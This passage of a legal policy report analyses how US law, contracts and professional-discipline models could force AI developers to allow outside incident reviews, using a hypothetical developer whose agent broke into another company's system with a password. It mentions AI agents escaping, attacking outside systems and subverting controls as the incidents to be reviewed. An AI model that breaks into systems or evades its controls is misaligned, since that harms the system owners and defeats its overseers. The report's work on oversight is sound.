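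The government could answer that Monsanto made its own pesticides too. The product's danger, and the connection between that danger and the data, justified the disclosure. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems is closer to a hazardous chemical than to a raisin, and records that explain the break-in clearly relate to that danger. The argument is strongest for models that have caused an incident or shown dangerous abilities, and weaker for a large model that has done neither.

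A state cannot always force disclosure, however, even when a product is plainly dangerous. Massachusetts once required cigarette companies to give the state the ingredient list for each brand, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the requirement as a taking of property. A developer would compare its training methods to those ingredient lists.

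Much of this dispute matters only if the government wants to publish secrets. If an investigator reads Larkfield's training code and keeps it confidential, competitors still do not have it. The investigator's physical visit should not be a taking either, at least if Larkfield holds a license that requires it to allow reasonable inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. But it added that the government can generally make access for reasonable health and safety inspections a condition of a permit, license or registration.

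A takings claim might not stop a federal review. The Court in *Monsanto* would not block disclosure when the company could sue the government for compensation afterward. That compensation could be large if officials published a training method worth billions of dollars, so they would have good reason to be careful.

### Writing rules for secrets

Before developers submit anything, the law should state what officials may publish. Otherwise, some protections in the FRONTIER Act could create the kind of expectation of confidentiality that Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. The bill exempts verifiers' reports held by the government from public records requests and lets developers redact trade secrets from the public version. If Congress later decided that the public needed to know how a training method had caused an incident, a developer could say it had relied on those protections. An express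 power to publish the cause of a serious incident would weaken that claim.

Oregon's experience also suggests that companies should have to justify each claim of secrecy. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports to the state, according to PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association. The Ninth Circuit rejected the companies' takings claim even though the state can disclose the secrets in the public interest, but Oregon had not published any of them. The companies have asked the Supreme Court whether firms in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their secrets to be safe, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*. xAI described its secrets too generally, which weakened its takings claim against AB 2013, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

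Larkfield might therefore have to list the passages it considers secret, explain the harm from revealing each one, and put them in a confidential annex. The agency could publish a disputed passage only after giving Larkfield, say, ten days to go to court. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this process. Officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad, but that clause gives the developer no hearing. A statute should also bar reviewers from working for a competing developer for a year or two, because even an honest reviewer would remember useful training methods.

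### Companies cannot stay silent, but employees can

The Fifth Amendment also protects individuals from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court has denied this privilege to corporations since 1906, partly because governments could hardly regulate companies that were free to withhold their records.

*Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied the rule to Randy Braswell, who ran two small companies. A grand jury demanded the companies' records, and Braswell argued that by handing them over he would be admitting that they existed and that he had them. The Court ruled against him 5–4 because he held the records on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had personally produced them.

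Larkfield's head of research would therefore have to hand over company messages about earlier password incidents, even if they showed that she had committed a crime. Larkfield also could not avoid written questions by assigning them to her and having her claim the privilege, because *United States v. Kordel* (1970) requires a company to appoint somebody who can answer for it without self-incrimination.

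In an interview, by contrast, the head of research could decline to tell investigators whether she had ordered staff to delete logs if she reasonably feared criminal prosecution. The possibility of embarrassment, dismissal or a lawsuit would not be enough. The privilege can also protect someone from having to say where missing records are. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that a union officer could refuse to testify about the location of union records he had failed to produce.

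Investigators can sometimes make up for a witness's refusal to answer by interviewing other staff or relying on logs. In the Hugging Face case, though, the few OpenAI managers who decided to resume testing on July 7 might refuse to explain why if they feared prosecution. Investigators might obtain their messages by subpoena, but those messages might not give the reasons for the decision.

### The lawyer who refused to answer

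The privilege against self-incrimination can limit a licensing authority's power to punish people who refuse to speak. New York disbarred Samuel Spevack after he invoked the privilege and refused to produce financial records or testify in a professional misconduct inquiry. In *Spevack v. Klein* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed the disbarment by five votes to four. Four justices reasoned that threatening someone's livelihood is a powerful way to make them talk, and a fifth agreed with the result.

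Congress could suspend Larkfield's license for withholding company records, because Larkfield has no privilege. But if Congress also licensed individual safety officers, an authority probably could not take away an officer's license just because she claimed the privilege. The dissenters in *Spevack* thought the public was entitled to demand candor from lawyers. The same concern applies to engineers who oversee dangerous systems. Under later cases, the government can address it by requiring answers, as long as it guarantees that prosecutors will not use them, or evidence derived from them, against the person who gave them.

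As a private employer, Larkfield can normally fire an engineer who refuses to cooperate, because the Fifth Amendment restricts the government, not private employers. That changes if officials are effectively directing the company's inquiry. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), a federal judge found that the government had outsourced its investigation of Deutsche Bank to the bank's lawyers. Gavin Black, a trader, had to speak to them or lose his job, so the judge treated his statements as compelled by the government. She denied him relief because prosecutors had not used the statements against him. An engineer could make the same argument if a statute required Larkfield to fire anyone who refused to talk to a reviewer.

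The safest solution is to let the government grant limited immunity to important witnesses. Federal law already allows many agencies to do this with the Attorney General's approval, and Congress could add a new AI board. Investigators should ask prosecutors first, because immunity can make a later trial very difficult. Congress gave Oliver North immunity to testify about the Iran-Contra affair, and an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI board should therefore keep immunized interviews confidential and publish conclusions that do not rely on quotes from them.

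### When lawyers run the internal investigation

Companies have attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It comes from the common law and evidence rules, so Congress has more room to change it than to change Fifth Amendment protections. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers sent questionnaires to managers about payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the tax authorities could not demand the answers but could still question the managers, because the privilege protects what people tell lawyers, not the underlying facts.

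If Larkfield's lawyers interviewed the engineer on the morning after the break-in, their notes would probably be privileged. Reviewers could interview her later, but she might remember less, or have learned which answers would cause trouble for her employer. A legal duty to investigate would not remove the protection. In a 2014 case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, a federal appeals court found an internal investigation privileged even though government rules required the company to have a compliance program. The court held that it was enough for obtaining legal advice to be one of the investigation's significant purposes.

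However, sending a technical report to a lawyer does not always make it secret. After a hacker stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. The bank claimed that Mandiant's report was protected because it was prepared for litigation. A federal court rejected the claim because Capital One had already been paying Mandiant for similar work and would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. The court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it.

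Developers can reasonably argue that employees will tell company lawyers about problems sooner if those conversations stay private. But a developer could have its lawyers supervise every technical inquiry so that outsiders never see a written account of the cause. The FRONTIER Act entitles verifiers to all information reasonably necessary for their work and does not mention attorney-client privilege. Courts would probably not read such general wording as abolishing the privilege.

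A statute should leave legal advice alone and require a separate factual record. Larkfield's engineers would have to write a timeline, list the tests they ran, and keep the results where reviewers could see them. Congress could also encourage voluntary disclosure of privileged material. In most federal courts, a company that gives such material to the government can no longer withhold it from people who sue. Congress made an exception for banks, which can show privileged documents to their regulators without losing the protection against anyone else. A similar exception for AI reviewers would remove a good reason for developers to refuse to share privileged material.

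### Can a private reviewer have public power?

The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving government power to a private body that acts without adequate government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected especially to giving companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them.

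The most relevant recent case for an AI industry body involves the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, of violating an order to stop mistreating customers, and began a fast proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found this probably unconstitutional because the firm might go out of business before any government official had considered the case.

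The ruling was narrow. It came early in the lawsuit, and the court let FINRA continue its proceeding as long as Alpine could seek SEC review before being expelled. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the appeals court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

The same month, the Supreme Court took a fairly permissive view of private assistance to agencies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company calculates figures that help determine how much telephone companies pay into a fund for communications services. The Court upheld this arrangement because the company advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

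When the investigators are private, it is uncertain whether government review at the end of a case is enough or whether officials must also control the investigation. Congress gave a private authority power to regulate horse racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2024 one federal appeals court objected that the authority could investigate, issue subpoenas and bring charges without the commission's prior approval. Two others upheld the law, partly because the commission could review penalties and change the authority's rules. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent all three cases back for reconsideration in light of its telephone decision.

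### How much supervision would an IVO need?

The amount of supervision should depend on what the private reviewer can do to a developer. The standards below are cautious readings of these cases, since no court has applied them to AI:

| Reviewer's power | Supervision that would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| Examine records and report findings | Government licenses the reviewer, sets standards and receives the reports |
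| Demand records or interviews, with a penalty for refusal | An official approves the scope and decides disputes before a penalty starts |
| Write binding rules on incidents | An agency approves each rule and can change it |
| Suspend or expel a developer | An agency can review the decision before it takes effect |

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act should have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The Under Secretary would license and supervise the IVO, and could see the material supporting its reports. The IVO could recommend corrections and refer violations, but only government officials could seek fines or issue emergency orders. This supervision is more important because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed.

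Access disputes are the bill's weak point, because its daily fines could build up before any official had decided whether an IVO's request was necessary. Congress could let either side take the dispute to the Under Secretary and bar penalties until she has ruled and Larkfield has had a chance to ask a court to suspend the ruling. She could order Larkfield to preserve the disputed records in the meantime.

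An industry body would need closer supervision than an independent IVO, especially if OpenAI's employees could vote on penalties for Anthropic. That would resemble the coal producers' power over their rivals. Congress could keep competitors off panels that investigate or discipline a developer, and require the agency to approve the reviewers selected. If the body had wide powers, a developer might also argue that the body's leaders were government officers, whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint. Alpine raised that argument against FINRA, and the appeals court did not resolve it.

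## Can a contract require what no statute does?

A contract can require a developer to admit investigators after an incident. The Defense Department already uses a clause like this, but it protects the department's own information and wouldn't cover most escapes by AI agents. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in late 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but the terms they have made public don't require either company to allow outside review of an incident.

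### What a review clause must contain

Suppose a hospital chain buys Larkfield's agents to handle its billing. It wants an outside review if one of Larkfield's agents ever breaks into somebody's system. The two sides' lawyers might start from very different drafts:

| Term | Larkfield's draft | The hospital's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "material" incident, as Larkfield determines | Any agent entering an outside system without permission, harmful or not |
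| Access | "Reasonable cooperation" | Logs, model version, training records and private interviews; preservation from the moment of discovery |
| Reviewer | A firm Larkfield appoints | The hospital's choice from a list both sides agreed at signing |
| Publication | Only with Larkfield's consent | The causes, with redactions the reviewer may disclose and dispute |
| Remedy | The hospital may end the contract | A fixed sum for each day of delay, and a court order for access |
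| Survival | None | Three years after the contract ends |

Under Larkfield's draft, the company could call the break-in immaterial and owe nothing further. It could also end the contract when the reviewers arrived, and because the draft has no survival term, their right of access would end too.

The remedy is the hardest term to write. If the hospital sued for damages, it would have to prove what it lost because no review took place, and it might have lost nothing measurable. Setting a daily sum in the contract avoids that problem, but US courts will enforce one only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. Courts order a party to perform its promise mainly when money would be inadequate. The hospital would have a fair argument for such an order, because it still wouldn't know why the agent used the password even if it were paid.

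### Why the victim usually cannot sue

Normally only the parties to a contract, and anyone they clearly intended to give that right, can enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a California county sued drug companies for overcharging its clinics. The companies had signed agreements with the federal government that capped prices for such clinics. The Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, because the agreements only recorded duties under a statute that Congress had left the government to enforce.

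The supplier whose records Larkfield's agent copied would have an even weaker claim, because the hospital's contract doesn't mention it. The contract could name outside victims and let them demand a review, but neither Larkfield nor the hospital would have much reason to add such a term.

### The Pentagon's incident clause

The nearest existing model is *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard clause in defense contracts, cited as DFARS 252.204-7012. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident on a covered system must check which computers, data and accounts the intruder reached, and report to the Defense Department within 72 hours. It must keep images (complete copies) of the affected systems, and the relevant network monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report. If the department asks, the contractor must also provide any other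 information or equipment needed for a forensic analysis.

Parts of this clause would suit AI incidents well. Its definition of a cyber incident includes a "potentially adverse effect", so some near misses count. The contractor must preserve evidence once it discovers an incident, even if no official has asked. It must also put the clause into subcontracts that involve the protected information, and ensure that any cloud company storing that information meets the same incident duties.

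The trigger is much less suitable. The clause applies when an incident affects unclassified systems that hold protected defense information, or affects support that the military has called operationally critical. Larkfield's agent ran on research computers that probably held no such information, and the system it damaged belonged to someone else. Even if the clause applied, it would mainly help the department find out what happened to its data. The clause gives no express right to interview staff and does not require anyone to publish a cause.

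It also sets no penalty of its own, so the department relies on its general powers to withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future ones. Withholding payment may put little pressure on frontier developers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their models for $1.

The False Claims Act gives the clause more force and is an exception to the rule that outsiders cannot enforce a contract. It penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money, and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle such a case. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110, and a consultant later put the score at minus 142. A Larkfield engineer who knew that the company had hidden a reportable incident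 while billing the department might be able to bring a similar case.

### Does agreeing to inspection waive the Fourth Amendment?

A contractor that has promised access might still object that an inspection is an unreasonable search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that objection in *Zap v. United States* (1946). Zap, an aeronautical engineer, did experimental work for the Navy under a contract that said his accounts and records would be "open at all times to the Government and its representatives". He paid a test pilot about $2,500 but billed the Navy for $4,000, and FBI agents auditing his books obtained a false check from his bookkeeper. The Court held that he had voluntarily given up his claim to privacy in records related to the contract to get the government's business.

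This case looks like much better authority for consent than the licensing cases, since Zap negotiated for a particular job and could have worked for other customers. But a statute also authorized the inspection, so the contract was not the government's only justification. The Court also noted that the agents came during business hours and used no force. Three justices dissented because they thought that agreeing to let officials read records did not permit them to take the check. Their distinction would give a developer another reason to refuse investigators a copy of a model.

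The 1946 *Zap* opinion is also not a binding precedent. Nine months after issuing it, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment in a one-paragraph order, *Zap v. U.S.* (1947), and told the trial court to dismiss the indictment. Later courts have still cited the 1946 opinion on consent.

At least one of those later courts read such consent narrowly. A Texas hospital had promised federal officials access to its records in return for federal funds. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the hospital had agreed only to reasonable searches, and that the proposed review was unreasonable because officials had no neutral plan for choosing which hospitals to examine. An incident clause should pass that test more easily, because an incident triggers the visit.

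### Could the government write a broader clause?

The executive branch could, without waiting for Congress, draft a contract clause requiring any company that sells AI models to the government to admit investigators whenever one of the company's AI agents enters an outside system. The closer the incident was to the product the government was buying, the more likely the clause would be to hold up in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the president had probably exceeded his purchasing powers by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Congress had granted those powers to make government purchasing economical and efficient, and the court did not think they extended to public health in general.

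A clause covering the models an agency uses, and the training that produced them, should therefore be defensible, but one covering every experiment in Larkfield's laboratories would be riskier. The government could argue that it needs to know how a supplier's agents behave in tests before it trusts them with its own systems. That argument seems reasonable when the tested agent is an early version of the one the government is buying.

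### Insurers, large customers and cloud providers

Liability policies commonly require the policyholder to report an incident promptly and cooperate with the insurer's inquiry, and a company that refuses may lose its coverage. An insurer could also require an independent root-cause review, much as nuclear insurers require reactor operators to belong to the industry's safety body. However, an insurer investigates to decide whether to pay the claim and how much to charge next year. It has no particular reason to publish its findings, and the policyholder has good reasons to object to publication.

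The threat also works only on a developer that needs the insurance. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at an October event in Washington discussed mandatory cover modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for nuclear power. They warned that AI risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses, so one flaw could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk, and standard policy forms introduced in January 2026 let them exclude generative AI. Making the cover mandatory would take a statute, and in that case Congress could require the review directly.

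Large customers can also ask for access, and the law requires some to do so. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. These terms must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects its service. If the service supports a critical function, they must also give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A small bank can therefore tell a powerful supplier that the bank isn't allowed to sign without these terms. But the rights concern the service the bank buys, so they would seldom cover an unreleased research model.

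Cloud providers have better evidence and can make a more serious threat. They may hold network records that a misbehaving agent cannot alter, and they can cut off the computing power a developer needs. If Larkfield's cloud contract required a review after any attack launched from rented computers, the provider could suspend the tests until Larkfield complied. But Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. A provider that suspended such a customer would lose revenue and damage its own investment. Some developers also train on their own hardware, so they have no cloud provider that could require a review.

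### Settlements with outside assessors and monitors

A company that would not volunteer for outside review may accept it to settle a government case. The FTC often ends privacy and security cases with a consent order, under which the company hires an outside assessor for up to 20 years. Violating the order can lead to large civil penalties, which only the government can seek.

Facebook's experience shows how little a weak assessment can reveal. Its 2012 consent order with the FTC required outside assessments of its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the program effective from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. These let the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and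 barred the assessor from relying mainly on what management said. Facebook also had to document any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users, and send the record to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

Prosecutors can require something similar in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a criminal charge but agree to drop it if the company meets certain conditions. One condition may be that the company accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who reports to prosecutors on whether the company is reforming. Typically the company proposes candidates, the Justice Department chooses one, and the company pays the monitor.

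The monitor's findings often stay secret. The British bank HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures that had let drug cartels launder money. One of its mortgage customers later asked a court to release the monitor's report. A trial judge agreed to release a redacted version, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2017.

Prosecutors can also reach an agreement without requiring an outside monitor. Boeing's 2021 agreement over two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, let the company report on its own progress. A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX two days before the agreement was due to expire. The Justice Department said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, but agreed in 2025 to drop the case. A judge dismissed the charge over the objections of many of the victims' families.

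These cases suggest that a reviewer can be useful even if the reviewed company pays, as long as somebody else chooses the reviewer and reads the report. An experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, supports this. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists arranged for some plants to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of this drop was due to the change in payment alone.

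A settlement might produce the first binding review of a frontier developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In a settlement, the state could ask for an assessor with access to future incidents, a published report and a penalty for obstruction. OpenAI would have to agree to these terms, which would bind no other developer.

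### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

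Anthropic's final terms with METR were more generous. NDTV reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question, but Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and practices. Newer evaluators get less generous terms. For instance, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs approval to publish. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

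OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

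Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

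That last rule would seriously limit an incident review. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored an alert, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the statement out of the report. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which is better than nothing, but they wouldn't learn what it was.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but argues that the program falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He is right about the published terms, because an OpenAI researcher does not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. But the program is a pilot, and OpenAI may widen access later.

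### The White House Accord and federal testing agreements

The one-page White House Accord of September 29 asks each signatory for four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The safeguards include measures to stop models from hacking "technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The outside auditor would assess whether the safeguards work as intended, rather than review incidents.

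The accord creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and it names neither auditors nor standards for their tests. The government has since added some dates. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and will aim for their board committees to meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing but do not make the promise enforceable.

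The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to write a common incident clause. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this cooperation may raise antitrust concerns and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first federal testing agreements in August 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the government's announcement, these memoranda of understanding would give it access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. The government did not publish the memoranda themselves. Such documents often record intentions without creating enforceable duties, though that depends on their wording.

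| Promise | Is it binding? | Does it cover incidents? | Who could sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Probably, but the full text is not public | METR may publish findings on them; no announced duty to open a review | METR |
| OpenAI and its four assessors | Probably, but the full texts are not public | Only if an incident fits the agreed scope and dates | The assessor concerned |
| White House Accord | No | It seeks to prevent them but requires no inquiry afterward | Nobody, under the accord itself |
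| First CAISI agreements | Uncertain without the texts | The announcement mentions none | At most, the government |

An evaluator with a right to sue may never use it. METR and Apollo need developers to invite them back, and a lawsuit could cost a small nonprofit more than it could recover. The FTC may also be able to treat a company's broken public promise as deceptive conduct. That threat is more credible when the promise is specific, such as a review by a named organization within 30 days of an escape.

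### Speed and bargaining power

Contracts take effect much faster than legislation. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's systems within five weeks of Amodei's pledge, while Congress has not passed any of the bills on outside review. The parties can also change a clause that works badly without asking a legislature.

The developers that most need outside review may be the least likely to agree to it. A company with a popular model can turn away a hospital that insists on a clause requiring outside review of incidents, because another hospital will buy without one. The government has more leverage, but a developer with plenty of private customers can decline to sell to it. Confidential terms also weaken customers' bargaining position, because a customer negotiating with Larkfield cannot find out what Larkfield has already accepted from others.

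Exclusive contracts could also leave other companies without a reviewer. According to the Reuters investigation, one measure under discussion would have prevented evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few groups have comparable experience, so an exclusivity clause at one company could keep the best available investigators from reviewing an incident at a rival.

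Anthropic and OpenAI could fix the largest gap themselves by adding an incident clause to their existing evaluator agreements. The clause would list the events that trigger a review, let the evaluator begin one without a new invitation, and still cover those events after the pilot ended. If the companies also published the clause, customers and insurers could copy it into their own contracts.

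## How do self-regulating professions and industries make their members submit to review?

Doctors, lawyers, auditors and stockbrokers have to answer their reviewers if they want to keep working. Refusing to cooperate is usually an offense in itself, so the reviewer does not have to prove misconduct first. Nuclear operators face similar but less direct pressure. Their industry's own institute reviews every plant, and insurers and the federal regulator make it very hard for an operator to stay out of the institute.

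Several of these groups accepted stronger review only after outsiders had exposed a failure. The closest model for an AI license is in auditing, where Congress requires a firm to agree in writing to cooperate before it can audit a public company.

### Medicine: licensing boards and hospital committees

State medical boards license doctors and can suspend or revoke their licenses. They can typically subpoena records and question the doctor. Many cases begin with a patient's complaint, and hospitals and malpractice insurers must also report certain events. Doctors usually hold most of the seats on a board, but state officials generally appoint them and courts can review their decisions. In California, a doctor who repeatedly fails to attend an interview without good cause commits unprofessional conduct. The state can also fine a doctor $1,000 a day for withholding records that the patient has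 agreed to let the board see.

Hospitals review much of doctors' work themselves. After an operation goes wrong, a committee of doctors may read the patient's file and ask the surgeon to explain each decision. The hospital's bylaws require the surgeon to answer, and doctors accept those bylaws when they apply for privileges (permission to treat patients there). A surgeon who refuses may lose those privileges and have nowhere to operate, even with a valid license. This is the closest that medicine comes to an incident review, because a single case can trigger it and the committee has ready access to the records and the people involved.

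The reviewers may also be the doctor's competitors. In Astoria, Oregon, surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership in a local clinic and set up a rival practice. Partners in the clinic later took part when a hospital reviewed him and moved to end his privileges. He sued under antitrust law and won about $2 million. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

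Congress had already responded to the jury's verdict with the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, because it feared such lawsuits would make doctors unwilling to judge one another. The Act protects reviewers from damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to find out the facts, gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believed the facts justified their action. Courts presume the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. The Act does not protect reviewers from civil rights claims.

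In return, hospitals must tell a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days after a professional review. They must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, so doctors should not be able to avoid a report by resigning. Every hospital must check the database before granting privileges.

Many hospitals seem to have avoided reporting. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found in 2009 that nearly half of US hospitals had not reported a single doctor in the database's first 17 years. The government had expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year and received about 650. Some hospitals may have had nothing to report, but hospitals can also avoid the duty by keeping a doctor's restriction to 30 days or less.

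In 2012, for example, a hospital in Plano, Texas, let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after several of his operations went badly wrong, and did not report him to the database. A woman died after he operated on her at his next hospital. The Texas Medical Board suspended his license in June 2013, and in 2017 a jury sentenced him to life in prison.

### Which medical records stay secret

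The 1986 Act protects reviewers from liability but does not make their records confidential. Nearly every state has a peer-review privilege that keeps those records out of malpractice suits, although federal courts have mostly declined to recognize one for federal claims.

Congress added a separate federal privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets a hospital send its analyses of errors and near misses to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects such reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain the analyses, though they can obtain the medical record and anything else the hospital keeps separately. For Larkfield, an equivalent privilege would cover the engineers' discussion of why the agent used the password but not the agent's logs.

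Hospitals choose whether to work with a patient safety organization. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals did, and that 80% of those thought the organization's feedback had helped prevent further harm. The 80% figure is only the hospitals' opinion, and the inspector general did not compare injury rates at hospitals that took part with rates at those that did not.

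### How well do medical boards work?

A doctor's chance of facing discipline depends heavily on the state. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (John Harris and Elena Byhoff, 2017) found about a fourfold range in federal data for 2010 to 2014, after adjusting for differences between states. The rates ran from roughly two actions per 1,000 doctors a year in Massachusetts to nearly eight in Delaware. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to vary that much between states, so much of the difference probably comes from the boards.

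*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) compared medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that larger boards, boards with more staff, and boards organizationally independent of state government disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no measurable difference. More frequent discipline isn't necessarily better, but staffing seems to matter at least as much as having members of the public on the board.

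Boards also fail to act on what hospitals report to them. In 2011 Public Citizen identified 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had reported action against their privileges. State boards had taken no action against 55% of them. Boards may sometimes have had good reason, since a hospital can restrict privileges over conduct that does not justify taking a license, but this seems unlikely to explain inaction against more than half the doctors.

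### Lawyers must answer, with two exceptions

State supreme courts license lawyers, adopt the rules of conduct and supervise the offices that investigate complaints. Most states have based their rules on the American Bar Association's models. Under Rule 8.1 of those models, set out in *Maintaining The Integrity of The Profession*, a lawyer may not "knowingly fail to respond to a lawful demand for information" from a disciplinary authority, lie to it about an important fact, or leave it with a misunderstanding that the lawyer knows about.

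The rule makes two exceptions, for clients' confidential information and for lawyers who invoke the Fifth Amendment. According to an official comment in the Maryland Rules' *Bar Admission and Disciplinary Matters*, a lawyer should invoke the Fifth Amendment openly and cannot use it afterward as an excuse for having ignored the question.

Some states require lawyers to do more than answer questions. *Bar Admission and Disciplinary Matters*, a rule in the Louisiana Rules of Professional Conduct, also requires them to cooperate with disciplinary counsel's investigation of any matter. This duty is useful because a lawyer can answer every question and still give investigators very little help. If a lawyer does not respond, many states can suspend them until they do.

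Most cases start with complaints from clients and judges. In many states, banks must also notify the authority when a lawyer overdraws an account that holds clients' money. Lawyers have a duty to report one another's serious misconduct. Illinois's supreme court enforced this duty in 1988, when it suspended James Himmel for a year because he had not reported another lawyer who kept a client's settlement. Reports from Illinois lawyers then rose sharply. An equivalent duty for AI companies might have led somebody to report the agents' earlier message boards.

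A duty to answer a regulator's questions does not help if the regulator does not pursue the complaints it receives. Thomas Girardi, a prominent Los Angeles lawyer, stole from clients for years. The State Bar of California opened 205 complaints about him over four decades, but did not publicly discipline him until after December 2020, when a federal judge in Chicago found that he had failed to pay at least $2 million to families of people killed in an air crash and froze his assets. California disbarred him in 2022, and a federal jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. An inquiry commissioned by the bar found that his connections with its staff had influenced how it handled complaints.

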